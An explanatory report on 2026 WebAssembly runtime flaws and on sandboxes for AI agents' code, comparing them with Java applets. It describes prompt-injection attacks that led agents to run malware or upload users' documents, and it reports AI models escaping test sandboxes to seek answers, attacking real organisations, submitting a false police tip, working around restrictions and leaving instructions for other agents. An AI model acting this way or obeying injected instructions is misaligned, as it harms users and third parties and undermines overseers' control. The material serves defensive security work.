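By 2026 Wasmtime had defences that Sun's JVM had lacked. Its developers wrote it in Rust, which prevents most memory errors outside sections marked `unsafe`. They tested it continuously by fuzzing, or generating large numbers of unusual programs to look for failures. Researchers had formally verified the lowering rules that Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, uses to turn its internal instructions into machine instructions.

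In spring 2026, developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego spent three weeks using language models to search Wasmtime for security flaws. They built a system of several AI agents that looked for flaws in the source code and tested each suspected flaw by writing a program to trigger it. The search concentrated on the two main compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch, and on parts of the runtime that use `unsafe` Rust. It found eleven security flaws, but yielded less after the first week and nothing new in the last.

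Wasmtime's developers released the fixes on 9 April, three days after *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) told users to expect them. The release also fixed a twelfth, low-severity flaw that a user had found in ordinary use. The project had never published so many advisories at once. It published three times as many as in all of 2025, and they doubled the number of critical flaws in Wasmtime's history.

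| Where the eleven flaws were | Critical | Moderate | Low | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 1 | 2 | 1 | Sandbox escape, a wrong return value, a crash of the host, a leak of host data |
| Cranelift compiler | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sandbox escape; a crash or a read outside the sandbox whose result the module could not use |
| Passing text between modules | 0 | 3 | 0 | Reading or writing outside the allowed memory, crashes |
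| Passing sets of flags between modules | 0 | 1 | 0 | A crash of the host |
| Reusing memory for a new module | 0 | 0 | 1 | A leak of the previous module's data |

Six of the eleven flaws, including both escapes, were in the compilers.

Winch's critical flaw was that it kept a 32-bit memory offset in a 64-bit register and assumed, sometimes wrongly, that the upper half was zero. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), a test program could reach up to 32 KiB before its memory and about 4 GiB beyond it, and variants might reach anything in the process. The test worked on ARM64 processors. Winch made the same assumption on x86-64, but it may not have been exploitable there. Hosts were at risk only if they had chosen Winch over the default compiler.

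Cranelift's critical flaw affected only ARM64. For some memory accesses, the compiler computed the address once for the bounds check and again for the access, and got different results. GCVE's *GHSA-JHXM-H53P-JM7W* (2026) explains that a module could pass the check with one address and then use another, which let it read and write arbitrary memory. This was possible only if the module used 64-bit memory, a later addition to WebAssembly, and the host had switched off either the Spectre mitigations or the use of hardware faults to catch bad accesses.

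The flaw was in the lowering rules that researchers had formally verified. A change in Wasmtime 32 had introduced it, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the developers updated the model, the verification tool reported the same bug that the language models had found. Unlike the early proofs about Java, Wasmtime's proof covered the real code, but an earlier version of it. The developers planned to move the verification into Wasmtime's repository so that it would check every change to the lowering rules.

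Testing had gaps too. The service that ran Wasmtime's continuous fuzzing did not offer ARM64 machines, though the developers don't know whether fuzzing on them would have found the two escapes. Their fuzzing also passed only valid text between modules, and they are more certain that trying invalid text could have revealed all three flaws in passing text.

Neither escape affected Cranelift on x86-64, though the moderate Cranelift flaw did. The Bytecode Alliance says this combination receives the most scrutiny because production systems have historically used it most. The result is consistent with heavy testing being effective, although the 2023 escape had affected the same combination.

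### More critical flaws by December

The first releases after April seemed less serious. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced no flaw worse than moderate, and May's file-opening flaw was in a host function. On 19 October, the project disclosed two more critical sandbox escapes in Cranelift, both rated 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the maintainers knew of no attacks.

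One flaw affected every kind of processor. Cranelift assigns each value in a function an ID and stores it in a limited number of bits. In a function with enough values, an ID could overflow, and the compiler would use one value in place of another. The other flaw affected ARM64. When a single branch instruction had more than about 256,000 possible destinations, the compiler could make it jump to the wrong place, at a distance the module controlled.

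On 4 December OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) listed another critical flaw, in which various jump distances could overflow at the extreme ends of their ranges. It affected every release line the project still supported. Each of the three flaws involves a quantity too large for the space the compiler had given it. Ordinary programs rarely come near those limits, which may be why years of testing had missed the flaws.

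October's flaws also left some hosts vulnerable even after they had installed April's fixes. The overflow in numbering values was absent from Wasmtime 43 but present in the older lines, so a host that installed one of April's fixes for version 36 or 42 still had a critical escape, even if it used Cranelift on x86-64. ARM64 hosts that had updated in April were still open to the branch flaw, whichever line they used. Version 24 never received October's fixes because support for it had ended in August.

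Stack.watch counts 65 vulnerabilities in the Bytecode Alliance's products in 2026, up from 6 in 2025. The figure includes other runtimes and many flaws that could only crash the host. The increase is probably due more to closer scrutiny than to worse code, since some of the flaws were several years old.

A runtime that interprets WebAssembly avoids the flaws of a machine-code compiler, but its own code must still be correct. An interpreter in WAMR, the Bytecode Alliance's small runtime, prepared each module in two passes. In November stack.watch listed a flaw in which the two passes could calculate different space requirements, so a malicious file could corrupt the host's memory before any of its instructions ran.

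### Did the design fail?

None of the compiler escapes contradicts the 2017 theorems, because in each case the validator correctly accepted the module and the compiler then translated it wrongly. That makes the flaws easier to repair than some of Java's. Sun redesigned class loading twice because it had not worked out what a class name meant, whereas Wasmtime's developers could correct the compiler without changing the language or breaking anyone's modules. Testers can also compare a runtime with the precise definition, which made it possible to confirm the ARM64 flaw with a formal model once the model was up to date.

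WebAssembly's design removed several of Java's problems. A module in the 2017 version has no constructors that can fail halfway and no class names for two loaders to interpret differently, and its permissions don't depend on searching the call stack. The formal definition still had some benefit, despite Wasmtime's advisories.

WebAssembly's formal definition offers no protection if a compiler translates the bytecode into incorrect machine code. Compiler mistakes weakened the sandbox in 2021, in 2023 and three times in 2026. They were of four kinds: extending a number incorrectly, computing an address incorrectly, trusting the upper half of a register, and running out of room for a large number.

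This second point matters more when deciding where to put a boundary around hostile code. The search in April stopped finding flaws after two weeks, yet the release lines that the developers patched that month already contained a critical one. A period with few advisories is therefore weak evidence that a runtime is sound, especially now that attackers can run the same kind of search.

A host can run the module and its runtime together inside a second boundary, such as a microVM or a process allowed only a few system calls. A module that escapes from WebAssembly still has to get through that boundary, and calls between the module and its runtime stay as fast.

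## 2023 to 2026: where AI agents' code is run and how those sandboxes have failed

An agent that calls tools one at a time has to read every intermediate result, but it can avoid this by writing a short program that makes all the calls and returns only the answer. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that their company, the network provider Cloudflare, found that presenting tools to a model as a programming interface can cut the text it has to process by 81%.

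After an AI agent writes a program, someone has to run it. The program may finish in a few milliseconds and never run again. To confine such programs, developers have tried methods ranging from filters inside their own application to a separate virtual machine for each user.

### How quickly a sandbox starts

The table gives the main results from Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives*, all from one Apple computer in September 2026. Pydantic, which makes Python tools, has an interest in the comparison because it sells a server version of its own sandbox, Monty, that customers run on their own machines. But it publishes its test script and explains how it took each measurement.

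| Sandbox | New sandbox, first result | Ten more commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, a restricted Python interpreter | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Standard Python on WebAssembly, in Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Daytona, a hosted sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide, another WebAssembly build of Python | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

Monty's figure is for a worker process that was already waiting, while the others started from scratch. Monty also keeps variables between commands, which the others did not do in this test, so each of their new commands had to repeat all the earlier ones.

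*Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) describes a test of 1,000 of Google's sandboxes, which took 500 ms on average to start, run a program and stop. The hosting company Fly keeps idle machines ready so that a customer can have one within a second or two.

A 200 ms delay hardly matters to one person waiting several seconds for a model to write the code. Varda and colleagues are thinking of services with millions of users, where memory also costs money. They also make a security argument, that developers may be tempted to reuse a slow-starting container for several tasks. Fast sandboxes are sometimes reused too. By default, Monty replaces a worker only after it has served 1,000 sessions, and a compromised worker could read data from the later ones. Pydantic's *Security Model* advises a limit of one session per worker when users don't trust each other.

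### Filters inside an ordinary language

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent's code inside the application and filter what it does. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does this by default in smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. According to the *smolagents documentation*, the library's own interpreter allows imports only from a list, refuses any operation that its developers did not define, and stops a `while` loop after a million iterations.

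The agent's code still handles ordinary Python objects. Python lets a program look inside most objects through special attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, and a harmless module may hold a reference to a dangerous one. The interpreter therefore has to block every route from harmless objects to dangerous ones.

Hugging Face's interpreter did not block every escape. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in version 1.14.0 that let code misuse permitted modules and functions to run anything on the host. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-5120*. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes a second escape, which was possible because the interpreter did not check every special attribute. To use it, an outsider had to use prompt injection to get the agent to write the hostile code.

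Both resemble Java's reflection exploits, in which an applet used an object it was allowed to access to reach one it was not. Hugging Face acknowledges that no local Python sandbox, including its own interpreter, can be completely secure, and recommends Docker or a hosted service for isolation. Users can also weaken the filter by adding to the list of allowed imports. NCC Group, a security company, advises against this and suggests writing a narrow tool for each outside service the agent needs.

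vm2 is a similar library for JavaScript programs that run in Node.js, outside a browser. It had at least four critical escapes in 2026:

- In January, vm2 failed to sanitise some callbacks, which are functions that one piece of code gives another to call later. BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escape in vm2 Library Allows Remote Code Execution* gives 3.10.3 as the first safe version.
- In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) reported that sandboxed code could get hold of the host's `process` object, which controls the running Node.js program. This worked only on Node 25, and the maintainers fixed it in 3.10.5.
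- The same day, OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) reported an escape through `SuppressedError`, a recent addition to JavaScript. Version 3.11.0 fixed it.
- In August, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) added an escape through host functions that change an object's prototype, from which it inherits its behaviour.

Java's restricted classes leaked to applets in much the same way as the `process` object did. The two flaws from May also show why such filters need constant work. Method handles gave attackers a new way out of Java's sandbox in 2011, and a new error type later gave them one out of vm2's.

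### An interpreter with nothing to filter

Monty's developers tried to avoid this by writing a new interpreter, in Rust, for a subset of Python. The program's objects exist only inside that interpreter, which has no instructions for opening files or network connections and so doesn't need to block them. When a program wants to read a file, the interpreter pauses and passes a description of the request to a separate component on the host, which determines how to handle it.

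A program run in Monty cannot use third-party libraries or most of Python's standard library, and its classes cannot extend built-in types. Monty can limit the program's memory and running time, but only if the developer sets the limits. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had an AI agent examine the interpreter and found that unsupported features generally produced clean errors and that the limits appeared to work.

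Like Java, Monty compiles source code to bytecode, but it doesn't need a verifier for what an agent writes because it accepts Python source and compiles it itself. The exception is saved sessions, since Monty can pause a program, store its state in a few kilobytes and resume it later. Pydantic requires that state to come unmodified from a trusted copy of Monty, which is a sensible precaution because attackers used serialized data against Java.

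A developer can give the program host functions, which run with the application's full authority. Pydantic warns that a function which reads any path it receives exposes the whole disk to the sandbox. But Pydantic has made accidental leaks less likely. The program can use only the methods and attributes of an exposed object that the developer has listed. If one of those methods returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also decided how to wrap that object, a default the Java library lacked.

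In spring 2026 Pydantic invited people to break out of Monty and read a secret. About 650 addresses sent almost 1.5 million requests, and the sandbox fell in less than 48 hours. Two mistakes had combined:

- The garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, overlooked some objects that were still in use. A list could disappear in the middle of an operation, and an object of another type could take its place.
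- A section of `unsafe` Rust assumed that this could never happen, so it treated the new object as if it were still the list.

This is type confusion, with the same consequence as in Java. Pydantic changed the garbage collector to keep every object the `unsafe` code is using, and said that without the `unsafe` code the first mistake would probably have caused only a crash. It then said it was confident that no memory-safety flaws remained, but the better guide to the risk is its admission that the collector's design still didn't rule out overlooking an object.

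The contest also exposed a mistake outside the interpreter. One entrant wrote to a fake secret file, and others read it and thought they had won. The Pydantic developer who wrote the file-access component had misused its interface, and blamed the mistake on how confusing the interface was.

Nobody escaped in the second round, which began in late May. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* says the company moved Monty into a separate process anyway, so that a crash would no longer stop the application and the operating system could kill a program that ignored its time limit. Someone who escapes would still control a process on the same machine with the application's privileges, but without the secrets in the application's environment variables. Prefect, whose software runs agents' code in Monty by default, helped fund the second round's prize because, in its words, "a sandbox escape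 is a host compromise".

### Python on WebAssembly, with JavaScript outside

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It supports almost all Python libraries, including many written partly in C. It is designed for JavaScript runtimes such as browsers and includes a bridge that lets Python call JavaScript.

When Pyodide runs on a server, Python code can escape the sandbox by calling JavaScript. WebAssembly still stops the Python interpreter from touching memory outside its own, but the Python program can use JavaScript to open files or start other programs. The workflow tool n8n ran users' Python in Pyodide on top of Node.js, and anyone who could edit a workflow could run commands on the server with n8n's own privileges. BeyondMachines' *Critical sandbox bypass reported in n8n automation platform* attributes the flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, to a failure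 to isolate Python from Node.js.

n8n's maintainers replaced Pyodide instead of trying to close the bridge. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* reproduces their advisory: version 1.111.0 offered ordinary Python in a separate task runner, and version 2.0.0 made that the default. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* lists every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0 as affected.

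Pydantic had tried to contain the JavaScript as well. Deno is a JavaScript runtime that can restrict which files and network addresses a program uses, and Willison (2025), in *MCP Run Python*, noted that Pydantic had adopted an idea he had explored two years earlier, running Pyodide inside Deno. This package, mcp-run-python, supplied a Python tool to agents. It had two flaws of its own:

- The bridge was open, so Python code could alter the JavaScript around it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* warns that it could replace the server's other tools with malicious versions while everything appeared to work normally.
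- The package's settings for Deno were too generous. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* reports that the agent's code could contact other services on the same machine.

The maintainers archived the project without patching the first flaw and moved to Monty. They say in their README, which Glama's *MCP Run Python* copies, that Pyodide and Deno were behaving as advertised. That seems fair, since the mistake was to treat a bridge between two languages as a boundary. Java had the same basic problem, because the confined program could reach a large library built for trusted code. Cloudflare bought Deno in October 2026, and the team plans to stop developing the runtime after another year.

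In *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly*, NVIDIA suggests running the model's code in the user's browser with Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. The server puts the code into a web page and the browser runs it, so a hostile program never reaches the server or other users' sessions. NVIDIA considers this more reliable than filters and cheaper than microVMs.

The user is still exposed, however. ChatGPT displays small web applications in a frame that the browser isolates from the main page. In October 2026 the security company Parameter Labs described how code in such a frame could get into the main page, because a mathematics library there accepted messages from any frame. Willison, in *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, explains that an attacker could therefore have used a shared link to steal the private data of whoever opened it. The library was a confused deputy,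 since it used the main page's authority on behalf of untrusted code. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought was rather low.

### Willison's MicroPython sandbox

Simon Willison develops Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring data. Its plugins run with all of its privileges, so a faulty or malicious one could leak private data. He also wanted Datasette's AI agent to write and run Python. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) sets out six requirements for a sandbox and presents an experimental package that tries to meet them.

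| Requirement | What the package, micropython-wasm, does |
|---|---|
| Users install it like any other Python package | Includes a 362 KB WebAssembly file and uses Wasmtime's Python library, which has ready-made builds |
| Memory and processor limits | Wasmtime caps memory and counts operations as "fuel" |
| Control over files | WebAssembly code has no access to files unless the host provides it |
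| Control over the network | The same |
| Functions that the host chooses to expose | 78 lines of C connect them to Python |
| Robust, supported and documented | Wasmtime has active maintainers, but the package is an alpha release |

He had considered JavaScript engines, because browsers constantly expose them to hostile code. But they are complicated and hard to embed, and most projects that connect Chrome's engine to Python carry warnings against using them for completely untrusted code.

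Python programs can create and run new code while running, so the sandbox needs a whole interpreter. Willison found no supported way to run Pyodide from a Python server, so he used MicroPython, a small version of the language for microcontrollers. A WebAssembly build of standard Python would have been more complete, but by Pydantic's figures it takes up about 54 MB with its library, and libraries partly written in C need special builds.

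An agent usually works in several steps, but the WebAssembly build ended the interpreter after each one, losing its variables. Willison solved this by starting the interpreter once and having it call the host for each piece of code in a loop. The host function waits until the agent has written the next piece, then returns it. The interpreter runs the code and passes the result to a second host function. Its variables stay in memory between steps.

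OpenAI's models wrote most of the package, including the C. Willison is not a C programmer, but he read the code, had two models explain it and tested it heavily. He argues that a serious mistake in it could at worst make the WebAssembly program fail with an exception. The C code runs inside the sandbox, so a memory error in it can't directly reach the host, but it could still change the program's calls to host functions. His argument also depends on Wasmtime, whose maintainers disclosed two more critical escapes that October.

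The fuel limit works, but Willison finds it hard to tell how much fuel a given program needs, and he isn't confident in his default of 20 million units. He calls it "deeply ironic" that he has added another immature sandbox to the ones he used to complain about. He accepts the risk of using the package himself but doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out, and it had not managed to. That is mildly encouraging, but one model's failure is weak evidence of security when Monty's flaw was found only after hundreds of people had started looking. He would like companies with professional security teams to adopt Python in WebAssembly and publish their work.

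### JavaScript isolates

Cloudflare runs agents' programs in isolates, which are separate instances of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can create one for a single snippet of code and then discard it. An isolate often runs on the same thread as the program that requested it. GraalVM's strictest sandbox policies are probably the nearest equivalent on the JVM, since they also give guest code its own heap within the host's process.

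In practice the agent has to write JavaScript, because Python loads and runs much more slowly there. Varda and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since models write every major language well.

The developer decides what the program can reach. One setting blocks the Internet entirely, and another sends each web request to the developer's own code, which can refuse it or add a password that the agent never sees. Varda and colleagues prefer to give the agent a few purpose-built functions, such as one that can only post to a single chat room, because a filter for web requests has to account for how the receiving service might interpret every part of a request, including its headers and parameters. Pressler's shallow sandbox for Java relies on the same idea.

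Cloudflare acknowledges that isolates are harder to secure than hardware virtual machines and that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. It therefore installs V8's security fixes within hours, adds a second sandbox around the first, separates customers it considers risky, and uses a processor feature that restricts access to regions of memory. Few developers who embed V8 themselves could do all that. For agents that need a full Linux system, Cloudflare has a heavier product, whose isolation its *Security model* describes as that of a virtual machine.

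### Restrictions from the operating system

A programming agent needs compilers, test tools and the user's files, which a small interpreter cannot provide. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and at first asked for approval before every command, file change or network connection. Anthropic later added a sandbox that uses the operating system's controls, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files but can write only in the project's folder, and by default they cannot use the network. The sandbox cut approval requests by 84%.

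Three of the flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 took effect before any of these protections applied. Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's code. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read the settings only after the user answers.

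Some products also try to filter out unsafe commands. Snowflake's Cortex agent had a list of commands it could run without approval, including one that displays a file. But the shell lets one command contain another, and the security company PromptArmor found that instructions hidden in a project's README could exploit this to make the agent run malware. Snowflake fixed the flaw. Willison doesn't trust such lists at all and prefers to assume that a command can do whatever its process is allowed to do.

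Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model instead of a list to judge commands. By Anthropic's figures, the model misses about 17% of actions that go beyond the agent's task. In August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded about 80% of the time. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and ran a harmless-looking program, and Python loaded a file from the archive in place of a standard module with the same name. Java's early class loaders had a similar fault, since they did not always look in the standard library first. In a few runs Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

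Reading files can be dangerous too. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste into Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. The prompt also told Claude to send the employee's cloud password file to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had no reason to treat them as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this.

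Containers can apply both limits by giving the agent a separate view of the disk. In Google's Cloud Run sandboxes, programs can read the application's installed software but not its environment variables, which often hold passwords. They have no outbound network access unless the developer allows it, and anything they write is held in memory and discarded afterwards.

When Claude runs code for claude.ai users, Anthropic puts it in a gVisor container on its own servers and deletes the files after the session. This is meant to protect Anthropic's systems and its customers from one another. Because gVisor had withstood years of attacks, Anthropic focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor.

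### Virtual machines and the doors in them

Claude Cowork does office tasks on the user's computer. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to be able to judge shell commands, so it chose to run the agent's code in a hardware virtual machine that uses the hypervisor supplied by Apple or Microsoft. The code can access only the folders the user has selected, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

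Anthropic at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent to help find out why, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left the generated code inside. Some customers' security teams objected that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards, which is less than the security teams wanted but more than Java offered in 1996, when applets left no record.

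Cowork's most instructive failure was in its network filter, not its hypervisor. The filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outsider hid instructions in a file, along with a key to the outsider's own Anthropic account, and Claude followed them and uploaded the user's documents to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, not the account. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the key issued to Cowork's virtual machine.

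Anthropic says that the standard components (the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor) have been dependable and that the failures were in its own additions. This is one company's account of its own products, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. But it is consistent with the failures in n8n, mcp-run-python and Monty's file component, where the fault was in recently written code that connected the sandbox to something else.

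Claude Code's web version runs in Firecracker. Willison asked it to test another virtual machine product, and the agent found that it couldn't start a virtual machine inside its own. It then used its access to the project to run the tests on GitHub's servers. Nothing had escaped and Willison was pleased with the result, but the code ran where Firecracker's limits did not apply.

More serious cases came from tests of models' hacking ability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken out of a sandboxed container and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to its test. The model also ran code in sandboxes at Modal, a hosting company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left those sandboxes open to anyone on the Internet and that the isolation itself had held.

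Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without Internet access. Anthropic and the company running the tests had misunderstood each other, and Claude did have Internet access.

Separate sandboxes can also share a resource by design. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes agents in isolated sandboxes that found a shared store of software packages and left instructions there for one another, which changed what the recipients did. Green worries that such instructions could spread between people's personal agents through email and shared documents, like a computer worm.

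## How far code written by AI agents resembles an applet

According to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, Java's original sandbox gave local code full access and confined code from the network. An agent's program fits neither group. The user's own tool writes it, often on the user's computer, so the 1995 rule would have left it unconfined. But its behavior may depend on a web page the agent has just read.

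Agrawal (2026), in *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code*, suggests describing the practice without mentioning AI, as a service that receives code from a black box, doesn't review every line, and runs it with the application's passwords. Few developers would knowingly do that with a snippet from a random website. Agrawal works for Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes, but the description is fair and would fit an applet equally well.

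The main difference is how much the person running the code can control. A browser had to take an applet as its author compiled it. An agent's operator can choose the language the agent writes in, the functions its programs can call and how long each program lasts.

### Trusted functions that can do too much

Most of Java's exploits escaped the sandbox by misusing the trusted library, so even a perfect verifier would have accepted them. The equivalent for an agent's program is everything it can call, including databases, web services and other programs. Agrawal points out that code running inside an application can inherit all the application's access, and that this is dangerous even without an attacker. For example, a program meant to set up a database connection may search the environment variables for settings and read passwords it doesn't need.

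The web offers an agent a wider range of actions than any library does. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. The form was open to the public, so Claude didn't have to bypass any security to submit it.

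Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and accessing data that was meant to be restricted. Some involved US government sites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

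Tests of hacking ability produced more serious cases. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in which Claude, connected to the Internet by mistake, attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from transcripts the review missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

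In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 Internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models in both sets of tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so these results don't indicate how often an ordinary agent would misbehave.

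Anthropic also searched its records of recent internal evaluations for cases in which a model had broken out of a sandbox. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports none among the evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, though models had taken advantage of various misconfigurations. Anthropic did this check itself, using automated monitors. Fortune (2026) reports, however, that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. But in most of the incidents that Anthropic has described, the model already had the access it misused, because someone had granted it deliberately or by mistake.

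### Permissions that keep growing

Few applications enabled Java's Security Manager, and most of those gave themselves every permission. Pressler adds on Inside Java that a complex application's list of permissions can be so long that nobody can easily tell whether it protects anything. Amazon uses formal methods to analyse policies even for its simple sandboxes.

Agents face similar pressure. Docker, which sells sandboxes for them, says that most genuinely useful agents can install packages and reach the network. Agrawal admits once putting a secret key in an environment variable, where any code in the container could read it, because a build needed outside data. A vendor's generalisation and one developer's admission are weaker evidence than Java's record. Still, there is reason to expect agents to do worse, because a Java application's needs changed only when someone updated it or its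 libraries, whereas an agent writes a different program for each task. A single policy for the agent has to allow everything any of those programs might need.

Asking users to approve each addition is unlikely to keep the list short, since Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its requests.

The alternative is to set permissions for each program separately. Agrawal compares this with giving a visitor keys to three rooms instead of a master key and a list of ten thousand forbidden rooms. An omission from the list lets the visitor into a forbidden room, while a missing key only keeps the visitor from finishing the job. The Security Manager also blocked whatever a policy didn't allow, so blocking by default won't stop permissions from growing on its own. An agent's program is short and has one purpose, so its list of permissions can be short too.

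### One boundary for many users

Java was on more than a billion desktop computers, so one flaw could give an attacker a huge number of victims. A flaw in a popular runtime for agents' code could also affect many users, as could a flaw in a server that runs many customers' programs in one sandbox. Agrawal's rule is to give each user a separate sandbox. A program that lists the files in its container then won't find other users' files, so their safety doesn't depend on a permission check inside the application. Agrawal warns that it is hard to switch to separate sandboxes once the rest of a system relies on shared ones.

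Attacking an agent can be less direct than attacking a browser. An attacker could write an exploit and send it to a browser as an applet, but someone using prompt injection has to get the model to write the exploit, and the model may refuse or make a mistake. That obstacle disappears if the agent installs a malicious software package, which, like an applet, is a finished program written by a stranger. On a hosted service, the attacker may also be a customer who can tell the agent exactly what to write.

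### What the operator can decide

Sun gave applets a general-purpose library because it couldn't know what people would build, but an agent's operator often knows what a program is for. Agrawal describes an agent that writes small JavaScript functions and runs them in isolates. A function that works with a user's data might receive only two objects, one for querying that user's records and one for writing to a log. Each query goes back to trusted code, which decides whether to allow it. The function has no direct network access, and it can't read the application's passwords because they weren't passed to it. A developer can review two objects far more thoroughly than Java's maintainers could review the 1,200 library methods that raised their own privileges.

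Agrawal's other example is an application that creates animations from a written description. Its agent has to copy a starter project, install packages and run a web server so that the user can see a preview. An isolate can't do that, so Agrawal uses a Linux container. The choice depends on the current step, and a single agent may use both:

| Step | Where Agrawal would run it |
|---|---|
| A generated tool function | Isolate |
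| Converting data from one form to another | Isolate |
| Installing packages or running a server | Container |
| Running a project's tests | Container |

So an operator can offer a handful of functions for part of an agent's work, but programming agents will often need much more.

The operator can also destroy the sandbox after each run, along with anything a hostile program has left in it. Agrawal recommends doing this even when the program fails, and setting a maximum lifetime. A sandbox that merely goes to sleep when idle may still hold the user's data. But an agent may work on a task for hours or days, as Husain (2026) notes in *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments*, and a sandbox kept that long gives a hostile program more time and more data to work with. Destroying a sandbox also does not undo what the program did outside it, and would not have withdrawn the false tip to the police.

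An operator could also require the agent to supply evidence that its program is safe. Proof-carrying code uses this approach, and Java later adopted a simple form of it, the stack map, for checking types. A browser maker would have struggled to get proofs from every applet author, but an agent's operator can ask the model for a proof with each program and send the program back if the proof fails.

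Agrawal suggests supplementing the sandbox with much simpler checks before execution: limits on length, a syntax check and a search for known dangerous patterns. Proofs could establish far more, but someone first has to state the rule precisely. "Use the customer's data only for the customer's purposes" is harder to state precisely than "never read past the end of an array".

### A spreadsheet and one permitted service

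Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise a spreadsheet of salaries paid in several currencies. The agent's program can call `read_sheet`, which returns a cell's contents as text, and `get_rate`, which sends text to an exchange-rate service and returns the reply as text. An outsider has put a note that looks like an instruction in one cell. The agent mistakes the note for part of the job and writes a program that uses `get_rate` to send the salaries to the service, where the outsider can read them.

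| Step | What the company wanted | What the agent's program does | Types in both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a currency code | Read a salary | `read_sheet` returns text |
| 2 | Send the code to the service | Send the salary to the service | `get_rate` accepts text |
| 3 | Use the exchange rate in the summary | Ignore the reply | `get_rate` returns text |

A bytecode verifier uses only the information in the last column, which is the same for both programs, so it must accept both or reject both. Proving the verifier correct would not help, because it isn't making a mistake. Permission checks don't help either, because both programs call the same functions and contact the same address. A hardware virtual machine would also let the salaries out through the connection that the operator had opened.

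Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, warns that lists of permitted actions can fail when an agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. Here the spreadsheet supplies both the private data and the untrusted content. The guide recommends a dedicated sandbox in such cases, but the sandbox helps only if it removes at least one of the three conditions.

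One remedy is to make `get_rate` narrower, so that it accepts only currency codes from a fixed list. The salaries then no longer fit in a request. The program could still pass on a little information through its choice of codes. With k codes to choose from, each request can carry up to

log₂ k bits.

Each request that names one of 160 codes can carry about 7.3 bits. A salary that is a whole number below one million takes about 20 bits, so three requests would be enough to send it. A cap on the number of requests limits the leak. Better still, `get_rate` could take no input and always return the full table of rates. The program would then control only whether and when to call it.

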